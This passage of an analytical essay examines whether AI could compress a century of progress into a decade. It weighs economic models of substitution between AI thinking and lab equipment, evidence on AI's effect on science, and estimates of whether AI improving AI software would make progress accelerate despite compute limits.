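where *m* is the yearly growth factor for thinking. The solution is 3.1, which multiplies thinking by about 80,000 over the decade. If thinking starts at twice the human level, as it does at parity, *m* is 2.85 and the total is about 35,000. Both are well below the ten-million-fold rise in the conservative scenario, which would still produce 170 to 180 years of progress. Under the square-root rule for running costs, the same scenario gives a 100,000-fold rise and 103 to 115 years, which leaves very little room for anything else to go wrong.

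The Cobb–Douglas form has a generous assumption built into it. However much thinking a laboratory already has, another 1% always adds 0.7% to its research effort, even if nobody ever buys another test tube. An alternative uses the same weights but makes thinking a poor substitute for equipment:

research effort = 1 / (0.7/C + 0.3/P)

As *C* grows without limit, 0.7/*C* approaches zero. With *P* fixed at 1, research effort can't exceed 1/0.3, or 3.3 times its starting level, and the pace of progress can't exceed 3.3^0.75, or 2.5 times its starting pace.

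Economists describe the difference with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. It is 1 in the Cobb–Douglas form and 0.5 in the alternative. The table leaves out the effect of ideas getting harder to find.

| Thinking multiplies by | Pace of progress, elasticity 1 | Pace of progress, elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.44 times | 1.38 times |
| 10 | 3.3 times | 2.1 times |
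| 100 | 11 times | 2.4 times |
| 10 million | 4,700 times | 2.5 times |

Once ideas do get harder to find, unlimited thinking from the first day produces about 18 years of progress in the decade at an elasticity of 0.5. Values in between give very different ceilings:

| Elasticity | Largest possible rise in the pace | Most progress in a decade with unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 times | 18 years |
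| 0.75 | 15 times | 57 years |
| 0.8 | 37 times | 83 years |
| 0.9 | 3,400 times | 231 years |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

With physical inputs fixed, the conservative scenario as published reaches a century of progress in a decade only if the elasticity of substitution is above roughly 0.89. Thinking would therefore have to be nearly as good a substitute for equipment as the paper assumes in its footnote.

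### What evidence bears on the choice?

The 70% figure can't settle the question, because a share of spending at one time reveals the weight on thinking but not the elasticity. Small changes in research effort can't settle it either, because the two models differ by only about 4% when thinking doubles.

It would help to know how the share of research budgets spent on thinking, meaning labour and AI together, changes as thinking gets cheaper. In the Cobb–Douglas version, that share stays at 70%. If the elasticity of substitution between thinking and equipment is 0.5, a tenfold rise in thinking with no more equipment cuts the share to 19%, because laboratories compete for scarce equipment and the price of thinking collapses. Nobody seems to have measured how the share changes for research as a whole.

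The 70% also includes wages for physical work. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers 207,000 research sessions, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), a news summary of it, reports that researchers in laboratory sciences spend about 40% of their time on physical tasks. Removing those tasks lowers the weight on thinking from 0.7 to about 0.42. The conservative scenario would then produce about 80 years of progress in a field like biology, even in the optimistic Cobb–Douglas form. On the other hand, MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that AI might take over some of what laboratories now spend on things other than labour.

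Anthropic's economists also modelled what would happen if AI did every non-physical step of research and budgets stayed the same. Radar Digital reports that output rises 15- to 16-fold in subjects such as computing and mathematics, but only three- to fourfold in biology, chemistry and materials science. The laboratory figure is coincidentally close to the 3.3-fold ceiling on research effort at an elasticity of 0.5. Both are model results rather than measurements, and Anthropic's model doesn't fully count the cost of equipment and materials. In that model, universal adoption of AI with its current abilities would roughly double output in computing and statistics and raise it by 41% in chemistry.

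The best historical example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experimental methods would have needed 300 billion research hours to produce what AlphaFold did in one year. At 2,000 hours a year, that is 150 million researcher-years, or 15 years of work by all the world's ten million researchers. Technology didn't jump forward by 15 years. Thinking replaced experiments almost completely at one step, which is evidence against a very low elasticity for that step, but drug developers still had to carry out the other steps.

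Elasticity also depends on how long people have to adjust. A laboratory can't do much with a thousand extra theorists in a month, but in ten years it can build equipment, automate procedures and switch to questions that need fewer experiments. An elasticity of 0.5 therefore seems too low for a decade, but there is little evidence that the elasticity rises to 0.89.

### Can fast fields make up for slow ones?

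MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress is an average, so fast fields such as mathematics and computational biology could make up for slow ones such as medicine. Whether they could make up enough depends on their share of all progress. Suppose that share is a fifth and everything else continues at its normal pace. For the average to be ten times normal, the fast fields would have to progress at 46 times their normal pace (0.2 × 46 + 0.8 = 10).

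These fields may also shrink as a share of the economy as they advance. American farming became enormously more productive during the twentieth century, but people only wanted so much food, and farming now makes up less than 1% of US output. Further advances in farming therefore add little to overall productivity. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge this in a footnote, but could reply that they define technological progress broadly enough to include scientific and other intellectual advances, so a century's worth of mathematical progress would count even if it had little economic effect. But their account of the last century includes penicillin, jet aircraft and nuclear power, and a decade of new theorems wouldn't feel much like living through the century that produced those.

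AI's progress has been uneven in the way we would expect if experiments hold research back. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall (2026) contrasts mathematics, where AI has solved open problems, with drug discovery and experimental biology, where it has had no similar success. Much of the difference comes from how results are checked. A computer can check a proof against formal rules, but to check a predicted protein function, someone has to make the protein and test it in a living system.

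### Better experiments, and more of them

A second reply is that abundant AI thinking would make each experiment far more useful. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human work to designing the best possible experiments and analysing the results.

There is surely something in this, since scientists run plenty of badly designed experiments. But having more candidates to choose from brings diminishing gains. If the value of possible experiments follows a bell curve, the best of 100 is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million is 4.9. Ten thousand times as many candidates don't even double the advantage. (The gain could be much larger if a few experiments are worth thousands of times more than the rest, which may be true of science.)

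All of this assumes that AI can recognise the best candidate. So far models have done poorly at judging research proposals, and in some fields they will be slow to get practice. Zitnik (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that a program can generate and score huge numbers of candidates in mathematics at negligible cost, whereas each test in biomedicine is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer. An AI learning from such tests gets sparse, late and noisy feedback.

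The other part of the reply is that physical inputs wouldn't stay fixed. If experiments were holding back everything else, they would attract a lot of money. People could move from desk work into laboratories, and robots could later take over the laboratory work. At an elasticity of 0.5 and with unlimited thinking, physical inputs would have to grow about 1.9-fold a year, or 630-fold in total, to produce a century of progress in a decade.

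MacAskill and Moorhouse give two rough estimates of how fast automated industry might expand. In the first, automated factories take two years to build copies of themselves and devote three-quarters of their capacity to doing so, which doubles their number about every two and a half years. If laboratories grew at that rate, unlimited thinking would produce roughly 42 years of progress. In the second, a $100,000 robot replaces $250,000 of manual labour a year and costs $25,000 to run, so it pays for itself in under six months. Reinvesting the income could more than double the number of robots each year, which is fast enough. But both estimates start from robots that can already do the work, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a fairly gradual build-up before that.

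Robots can't yet do most laboratory work. Stanford biomedical data scientist James Zou told Hall that automated laboratories are mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Automated laboratories can also be prohibitively expensive.

### Do AI researchers have special advantages?

MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that AI researchers could do things no human can, such as training for the equivalent of a million years on a five-year-old branch of mathematics, or knowing many fields well enough to carry ideas between them. The paper cites Einstein's general theory of relativity as an advance that came from mathematics, persistence and thought experiments as much as from data.

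This reply is weaker against the physical objection than it seems. At an elasticity of 0.5, the ceiling applies even with unlimited thinking, so cleverer thinking can raise it only by reducing the need for experiments. Sometimes it would, because a good enough theory can make many measurements unnecessary. But even Einstein's theory of general relativity, finished in 1915, needed observations of an eclipse in 1919 before most physicists accepted it.

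A physicist's recent experience suggests that current AI benefits from knowing many fields, as the paper predicts, but may not know what matters in them. Schwartz (2026), in *Claude-shaped science*, describes building a toolkit for exact calculations with Anthropic's Claude, which found uses for the same methods in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. The connections were often technically correct but scientifically unremarkable, so Schwartz worked with experts in those fields to steer the tool towards questions they cared about.

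### What scientists report

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. In a 40-hour week, that would let them do the same work in 33 hours, a speed-up of about 21%. They put most of the saved time back into research.

Testing doesn't seem to have kept up. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk, and 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research. We would expect a growing backlog if thinking and experiments were poor substitutes for each other. But it could also be fairly harmless, if scientists are collecting more ideas so they can test only the best. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Mihai Codreanu says the study didn't examine the quality of the hypotheses, though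 he suspects many are worth considering.

Nearly nine in ten respondents who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of that time checking its work, and 46% spend more than a quarter. If checking takes a quarter of the seven hours saved, the speed-up falls from 21% to 15%. About half of the respondents also said AI encouraged safer projects.

These figures are scientists' own impressions, and programmers have badly misjudged how much AI helped them. Hall adds that the scientists came from online panels, which may over-represent frequent users of AI. The comparison between growing and shrinking backlogs is probably more reliable than the estimate of seven hours saved, since people can see a backlog more easily than they can estimate time saved.

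### Is there more research?

If AI were speeding up science as a whole, the effect should eventually show up in what scientists produce. In *Where is the acceleration of science?*, Brand (2026) looked for this effect in June using arXiv, a site where researchers post papers. The number of papers in the site's AI category had more than quadrupled in recent years, but elsewhere the acceleration was slight and recent. Authors who had posted before 2020 were putting their names on more papers each year, but the increase disappeared when Brand divided the credit for each paper among its authors.

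The papers hadn't changed much either. Mathematical papers contained no more theorems than before. Brand had AI check 4,800 proofs, reasoning that it would find fewer errors if mathematicians were already using AI to review their work. The error rate had, if anything, risen in 2025.

Mathematics needs almost no equipment, yet it showed no acceleration by these measures. That is a problem for people who blame laboratories for slow progress, as well as for AI enthusiasts. Brand suggests that scientists aren't used to so many ideas at once, have limited attention for understanding AI's work, and find the best models expensive. Most of the data also predates the models that solved famous problems in the autumn of 2026, so the analysis is weak evidence about what those models can do.

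A randomised trial avoids some of these difficulties. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a trial that gave 400 social scientists access to the company's coding agent for two months. Over six months, these researchers began 14% more empirical projects than a control group but did not submit or post more papers. The groups differed only modestly in their AI use (42% against 35% for data analysis), and six months is a short time to finish a social science paper. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat the number of projects started as a measure of progress.

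Scientists may also be using AI mainly for tasks that contribute less to discovery. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages to ChatGPT. Radar Digital reports that in Anthropic's study, generating ideas and hypotheses accounted for only about 4% of sessions in the ordinary version of Claude, although the scientists interviewed considered it the most important activity for new discoveries.

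### Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's view

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they argue that the pace of that transformation will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. They say that AI company leaders who predict a century of progress within a few years ignore this. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

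They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. Unlike many sceptics, they go on to ask whether computer simulations or reformed regulators could make testing faster. Their position is therefore compatible with a large acceleration if institutions change.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's best answer is that countries compete. If most countries kept slow permits and one waived them, that country could soon have most of the world's industry, and the others would be under great economic and military pressure to follow. The pace would then depend on the most permissive country rather than the average one. They are also forecasting technological progress, which can happen well before the technology is widely adopted. A new weapon, for example, can be dangerous even if hospitals and schools are slow to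 adopt new technology.

Covid vaccines are a useful test because almost everyone wanted to hurry. Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it that December. MacAskill and Moorhouse complain that a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results, perhaps because of a rule requiring 15 days' notice. That delay was serious in a pandemic, but it took up less than a tenth of the year, most of which went on testing and manufacturing. Organisations moved much faster than usual under pressure, which supports the argument from competition, but they still had to give the vaccine to thousands of people and wait to find out whether it worked.

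Competition should therefore speed up research most where delays come from rules and habits, and least where they come from biology. The effect should be especially strong where an organisation can invent something, test it on a computer and use it at once without anyone else's permission, as an AI company can with better software for its own research.

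## Would AI that improves AI make progress accelerate?

Once AI does the research on AI software, each improvement helps AI find the next one. This software feedback loop accelerates progress only if the growth of the AI workforce outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Estimates that treat researchers as the only input mostly suggest that it would. The main reason for doubt is that AI research also needs chips for experiments, and the loop doesn't supply more chips.

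People who argue publicly about "recursive self-improvement" often mean different things by it. Some use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth accelerate, or for research that needs no people at all (METR, 2026).

### When does the loop accelerate?

The usual model is a version of the idea production function:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

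*A* is now the quality of AI software, and *E* is the research effort to improve it. λ and β mean the same as before, though their values for software may be quite different from those for the whole economy.

Suppose AI has taken over all of the research and the number of chips stays fixed. If *A* measures how cheaply a model runs, doubling it allows twice as many AI researchers, so *E* is proportional to *A*. Putting E = kA into the equation gives

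dA/dt = k^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

and dividing by *A* gives the growth rate of software quality:

(dA/dt) / A = k^λ A^(λ − β)

Each time software quality doubles, the larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and the increased difficulty of finding new ideas divides it by 2^β. Growth therefore speeds up as software improves if r = λ/β is above 1, and slows down if r is below 1.

As with technology as a whole, steady past growth is enough to calculate r, but not λ or β. Dividing the growth rate of software quality by the growth rate of effort gives r. If the number of researchers doubles every two years and software quality doubles every year, r is 2.

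Chan and colleagues note that existing estimates of r for AI measure how efficiently models are trained, not how efficiently they run, which makes the step from *A* to *E* less secure. Under the square-root rule, doubling training efficiency allows only 1.4 times as many copies to run, so *E* is proportional to the square root of *A* and r has to be above 2 for progress to accelerate. If a developer used the gain to make models smarter instead, the threshold would depend on how many ordinary researchers the extra intelligence was worth.

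### Estimates of r

MacAskill and Moorhouse took their evidence from the survey by Erdil and colleagues, which has estimates for computer vision, how much practice a program needs to learn a task, and two kinds of mathematical software. They concluded that doubling research effort generally more than doubles the performance or efficiency of software. The cognitive science researcher who criticised their paper objects that all four fields cover a much narrower range than the abilities an AI researcher needs. The data for the two AI fields cover only ten years and four years, and Erdil and colleagues warn that every estimate has serious flaws.

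Moorhouse replied that returns don't obviously diminish faster in broad fields than in narrow ones. A narrow field could run out of ideas sooner, since there may be only so many ways to improve a program that plays draughts, for example. The reply answers the point about narrowness but not the one about data.

In 2025 Anson Ho and the economist Parker Whitfill made new estimates for three fields of AI. Chan and colleagues report these estimates with 90% intervals. The last row of the table is an estimate by Erdil and colleagues, with an approximate 95% interval from Tadepalli.

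| Field | Central estimate of r | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Computer vision | 1.3 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.2 | 0.38 to 2.71 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

Ho and Whitfill used academic publications in each field as a stand-in for research effort. For output, they used estimates of the average rate at which software efficiency had improved, and assumed that the rate was constant. A count of papers on language leaves out some relevant research, for example the computer vision work that inspired the "residual connections" used in transformers. Their estimate of r is too low if the missing effort grew more slowly than the effort they counted, and too high if it grew faster. Assuming a constant rate could also miss a recent acceleration from reasoning models.

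They therefore tried a second measure, which combines OpenAI's staff and its compute from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew 2.3-fold a year and spending on compute 3.7-fold, while software efficiency in language models grew about threefold. They guess that two-thirds of the company's research spending went on compute, which gives

r = ln 3 / (0.67 × ln 3.7 + 0.33 × ln 2.3) = 1.1 / 1.15 = 0.96

The same field therefore has an r of 1.9 or just under 1, depending on what counts as research effort. OpenAI also benefits from academic research, which this measure leaves out.

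Ho and Whitfill think further statistical work on such data would add little, and they call for experiments instead. One would randomly assign compute budgets to researchers and compare how much each group improved an algorithm. Another would test whether methods that work in small models also work in large ones, although only a few companies could afford the largest tests. A third would measure how much software progress comes from better training data. One reader preferred to study what stops AI from doing particular research tasks, such as its need for large amounts of data. That would help predict when automation will arrive, but not whether progress would accelerate afterwards.

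### Ten times faster in 17 months

Chan and colleagues calculate what an r above 1 could lead to. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's three fields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so λ − β is 0.39. Each doubling of software quality makes progress 2^0.39 = 1.31 times as fast, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. Progress becomes ten times as fast after log₂(10) / 0.39 = 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine. They start from an estimate that software improvements currently double training efficiency every 4.5 months:

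4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

Ho and Whitfill's intervals also allow a very different outcome. The low end for computer vision is an r of 0.73. With λ at 0.73 and β at 1, each doubling takes 21% longer than the one before:

| | r = 1.39 | r = 1 | r = 0.73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
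| Third doubling | 2.6 months | 4.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Fifth doubling | 1.5 months | 4.5 months | 9.5 months |
| Ninth doubling | 2 weeks | 4.5 months | 20 months |
| All nine | 17 months | 3.4 years | 8 years |

With the lower r, software still improves about 500-fold, but it takes eight years and the pace keeps falling.

The tenfold pace describes only the end of the 17 months. Nine doublings would take about 40 months at today's pace, so progress over the whole period is on average 2.4 times as fast as now. (The formula also gives infinite growth less than two months later, so it must break down at some point.)

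The starting pace also matters. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, as MacAskill and Moorhouse assume, the first doubling takes 7.6 months and the tenfold pace arrives after about 29 months. But Chan and colleagues start from the pace of today's mostly human workforce, and their calculation leaves out the jump in workforce size that would probably come at the start of full automation.

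### Why is λ above 1?

A λ of 1.40 is odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Researchers duplicate some of each other's work, so doubling their number should make progress less than twice as fast. Tadepalli caps λ at 1 in his model, and MacAskill and Moorhouse use 0.75 for technology as a whole.

Researchers in a bigger field might sometimes get more done per person, for instance by sharing tools. A likelier explanation is that the estimates include the effect of something else that grew along with the number of researchers. Suppose progress depends on the number of researchers to the power of 0.7 and on chips for experiments to the power of 0.7, and both grow at the same rate. Someone who counts only the researchers would estimate λ at 1.4. If the supply of chips then stops growing, λ is only the researchers' own 0.7, and with β still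 at 1.01, r falls from 1.39 to 0.69.

Chan and colleagues accept that their estimates of r could be too high, because the data come from years when compute was growing very fast. They also say r could be higher than estimated, for example because most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run.

The value of λ matters even if r is right, because λ = 0.75 and β = 0.54 would fit the past about as well as 1.40 and 1.01. But λ − β would then be only 0.21, and progress would take about 16 doublings, or 30 months, to become ten times as fast. That is a roughly 60,000-fold improvement, and software may reach its limits before improving that much. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's more cautious calculation, a feedback loop stops after ten doublings on average. At that point, progress would be only about four times as fast as today.

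### Chips for experiments

AI researchers would need chips to run on, and more chips to test their ideas. To find out whether a change to a training method helps, a company usually has to train models with and without it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute for experiments and 10% for the final training runs of its products. If there are only enough chips for a limited number of experiments, a thousand times as many AI researchers may spend much of their time waiting to run theirs.

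Ho and Whitfill show how much this could matter by combining thinking and experimental compute in the Cobb–Douglas form from the previous section, with a weight of two-thirds on compute. If compute is fixed, extra thinking has only a third of the effect it would have if compute grew too, so each estimate of r must be divided by three. The central estimate for language models falls from 1.9 to 0.63, and the other two fall to about 0.4. All three central estimates are then below 1, and only the very top of the interval for language models (3.21 / 3 = 1.07) is above it.

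The Cobb–Douglas form assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out the condition for other values:

| Elasticity between thinking and compute | The loop accelerates if |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ is larger than β |
| Exactly 1 | λ, multiplied by the weight on thinking, is larger than β |
| Below 1 | β is negative, so that ideas get easier to find |

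If the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor is below 1, the fixed supply of compute caps research effort. Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β implausible because a fixed number of human researchers could then have caused an intelligence explosion without AI.

To estimate the elasticity, they look at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek responded as computing became cheaper relative to wages between 2014 and 2024. Compute and labor are good substitutes if compute per employee rises by a larger percentage than the ratio of wages to the price of compute. The estimated elasticity is 2.58, so a shortage of compute would not stop the loop.

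Their second version replaces compute with the number of experiments near the size of the company's largest models. As those models grow, a realistic test of a new idea needs more compute. The estimated elasticity in this version is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

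Neither result deserves much weight. There are only 27 yearly observations, and the companies don't usually publish how much compute they use for research. Whitfill and Wu assume it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant in the version meant to measure the effect of experiments. They warn that the resulting estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio has changed. The estimate cited above, with 90% of compute going to experiments, implies that research compute was nine times training compute, not a third of it. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the result if the true ratio was constant, but nobody has shown that it was.

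The more encouraging result is also fragile. With data from 2020 onwards, the elasticity is 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, which is easily compatible with a value below 1. Calculating the price of compute differently gives 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe this as similar to their main finding, but it falls on the other side of 1, the threshold that determines whether the loop can accelerate.

### Replies to the compute objection

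One reply is that compute per researcher has grown enormously over the past decade. If compute and researchers were poor substitutes, extra compute should be almost worthless by now, and companies should be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on it as it gets cheaper. Instead, that share has grown. This is good evidence against a shortage of raw compute, but much weaker evidence against a shortage of large experiments, because training runs have grown roughly as fast as companies' stocks of chips. The number of near-frontier experiments a company can run may therefore hardly have changed.

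A thought experiment challenges this second version. It supposes a company that has OpenAI's chips, but whose staff think a tenth as fast and are less talented. If experiments and thinking can't replace each other at all (an elasticity of zero), the staff already have more chips than they can use. That seems wrong, because they could run every test at a larger scale or have a computer search through thousands of designs. The example makes an elasticity of zero hard to believe, but it doesn't show that the elasticity is above 1.

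AI might also learn more from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size is just as informative, a company can run a thousand times as many. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage like this doesn't change their condition, because it raises the number of useful experiments only once. For the loop to keep accelerating, AI systems would have to keep getting better at predicting how large models will perform from tests on small ones. Chan and colleagues say that people can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, and think that more research could improve this. But small tests would have understated the transformer's advantage, most of which appeared only at large scale.

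Even a feedback loop that fades could first speed up progress a lot. If thinking and experiments start with equal weight, unlimited thinking would double research effort at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and raise it 16-fold at 0.8. Progress would then level off at a much faster pace than today's, or slowly decline from that pace as ideas got harder to find.

Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a response to the *AI 2027* scenario, makes a more practical case against the loop. It argues that much of machine-learning research consists of exploring data, building intuitions and betting on a large training run because of a hunch. AI is good at raising a narrow score by trial and error, but the decision to try training GPT-3 came from a different kind of work. The article also predicted that companies would have too few chips to let automated researchers use billions of dollars'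 worth of them.

The prediction about chips has turned out to be at least partly wrong. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, although that share may have started very small. The argument about hunches has held up better, because new models still judge research proposals poorly.

### What if AI can't do all of the research?

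The condition that r is above 1 assumes full automation. If people always had to do a fixed share of the work, the speed-up would have a fixed limit.

But the share of work that only people can do need not stay fixed. Tadepalli estimates that each time AI's time horizon doubles, AI becomes able to do about 60% of the work that only people could do before. If people start out having to do 40% of the work, the next two doublings would cut their share to 16% and then 6.4%. The largest possible speed-up would rise from 2.5-fold to about 6-fold and then 16-fold. Progress can keep accelerating even if AI never does all the work, as long as the human share shrinks fast enough.

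Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find a similar result for an economy with several kinds of research. In their model, advances in one field make research in others more productive, and a richer economy can pay for more research. Together, these two kinds of feedback can overcome diminishing returns that would stop a software loop on its own. In a simple simulation, automating all of software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors makes growth become infinite within six years. Tasks that are hard to automate don't change the result if automation advances fast enough.

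The infinite growth is a feature of the equations, not a forecast. Part of the acceleration in the simulation comes from other technologies and from investment, so it isn't evidence that software would be enough by itself. The simulation does show that a software loop with r a little below 1 could still be part of a larger loop that accelerates. The larger loop would probably be slower, since companies have to build factories and data centres. How fast automation would have to advance is also unknown in practice. According to Chan and colleagues, there are no good data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would slow the rest.

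### How near is the threshold?

Companies are still some way from full automation, so it would be useful to know how strong the loop is now. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham and eight other economists derive a condition for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in chips or staff. They multiply three numbers:

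- the return to research, which is how much algorithmic efficiency improves for a given rise in research effort
- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve

Progress accelerates if the product of the three numbers is above 1. They put the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been growing about threefold a year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and estimate that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points. The middle number, the gain in research productivity from each extra point, then has to be above 1/6.5, or about 15%.

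Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which dates from early 2025, when AI gave programmers little or no measurable help. Anthropic's staff later said AI had made them four times as productive, which is a gain of 9% per point (4^(1/16) = 1.09). Kwa's estimate of 2.5 times, rather than four, implies a gain of only 6% per point. To reach the threshold, AI would have had to make the staff more than nine times as productive over the same 16 points.

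The economists think the gain per point is increasing, which an average over 16 points would not show. If the whole fourfold improvement had come with the latest ten points, the gain would have averaged 15% per point, right at the threshold.

The threshold is also uncertain. The economists list estimates of algorithmic progress as high as tenfold a year when they include improvements to the whole process of building a model. The table changes only the rate of algorithmic progress and keeps their other assumptions. Its first row uses the 2.1-fold rate that Gundlach and colleagues' results imply.

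| Algorithmic efficiency improves each year by | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | 0.68 | 23% |
| 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

At tenfold, the staff's answer of 9% would mean that self-sustaining acceleration has already begun, while Kwa's figure would fall just short. In a note published by METR, two of the economists describe the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft. They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

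The loop might also accelerate only some kinds of AI progress. Some of the work that AI does best, such as making software run more efficiently, offers limited gains. If a program uses 50% of a chip's capacity, its speed can at most double. The economists therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI makes rapid gains on one part of the problem until another part holds it back.

Training data could have a similar effect. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace of progress after 2028. Models can generate their own training data in mathematics and programming, but in biology new data may have to come from experiments, which take time. A company could then have AI systems that are superhuman at improving algorithms but much less capable at everything else.

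### More AI researchers, or more capable ones?

The standard equation implies that a large enough group of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. His model separates two kinds of improvement that r normally combines. Efficiency is how much work AI does per unit of compute on tasks it can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all.

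An intelligence explosion needs improvements in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still have to do limit how fast progress can go. If only capability improves, AI can do more of the tasks, but a fixed number of chips has to cover all of them and the AI workforce never grows. Each kind of improvement therefore has its own version of r, and the lower one determines whether progress accelerates.

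For efficiency, Tadepalli divides the growth rate of inference efficiency (2.5-fold a year) by the growth rate of research staff at AI companies (about 2.4-fold a year), both as natural logarithms:

0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

For capability, Tadepalli combines the growth of time horizons with the range of task lengths in METR's tests, and counts only the 46% of horizon growth that another study attributes to software. The result is 3.45. Both numbers are above 1, but their 95% intervals, 0.45 to 2.52 and 0.60 to 8.22, extend below it. When he draws all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both conditions hold in 49% of cases. He stresses that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, since he chose the ranges to cover the published estimates.

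Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of cases, so the growth of inference efficiency is unusually important. An explosion occurred in 85% of the fifth of cases where inference efficiency grew fastest, and in none of the fifth where it grew most slowly. If it grows 3.2-fold, as the open-model prices suggest, the efficiency figure rises from 1.07 to 1.35.

The figure of 1.07 is probably still too high, because Tadepalli counts only staff as research input and deliberately leaves out limits on compute for experiments. Using Ho and Whitfill's combined growth rate for staff and compute lowers it to 0.92 / 1.15 = 0.80. This is below 1 even before accounting for the supply of chips, which would stop growing.

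The capability figure may also be too high. It assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI, which holds reasonably well for software. But choosing between two research proposals can take a person less than an hour, and some of the best models do no better than chance at it. If many of the tasks that people still do are hard for AI for reasons other than length, then as time horizons grow, AI will automate those tasks more slowly than Tadepalli's model implies.

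### What odds do people give?

Moorhouse was a little more doubtful in his reply to the critic than in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which gives an accelerating software loop roughly even odds. He put the chance at "maybe" 40% and said such an explosion was not at all guaranteed but worth taking into account.

Other forecasts are lower mainly because they have a deadline. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a METR survey from August 2025 on whether the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and superforecasters gave it 8%. To triple by then, AI would first have to become good enough at research, while Moorhouse's 40% sets no date for that. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help. Multiplying Clark's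 60% by Moorhouse's 40% gives 24%, close to the experts' 20%, although the three forecasts define the event differently.

Automation has advanced faster since 2025 than most forecasters expected, so the survey's answers look too low. But Moorhouse's 40% depends on r, and the evidence on r has not improved in the same way. If chips for experiments are held fixed, most central estimates of r are below 1, so 40% still seems reasonable for software alone, and perhaps a little high.

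## Does research effort build on itself like a growing stock?

Research effort builds on itself only indirectly. It is a flow, the thinking done in a year, and none of it carries over to the next. Chips, the quality of AI software, and knowledge are stocks that do last. AI research effort keeps growing only if these stocks grow and companies keep using them for research. When AI improves AI software, today's research effort increases later effort, but each round of improvement takes time, and there is some limit to how far the software can improve.

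For any one year,

AI research effort = chips × share of them used for research × work done per chip

Chips break and become outdated. Suppose a company loses a fifth of its computing power this way each year. To go from 100 units to 250 in a year, it has to buy 170, because only 80 of the original units are left. At that pace the losses hardly matter, but they matter a lot once growth slows. If the company grew from 40 units to 100 last year, it bought 68. If it keeps buying 68 a year, its stock rises to 148, then 186, and eventually levels off near 340, where purchases only replace losses. If it stops buying, it has about a tenth of its computing power left after ten years. Software improvements don't wear out in this way, so an algorithm that halves the cost of running a model continues to do so.

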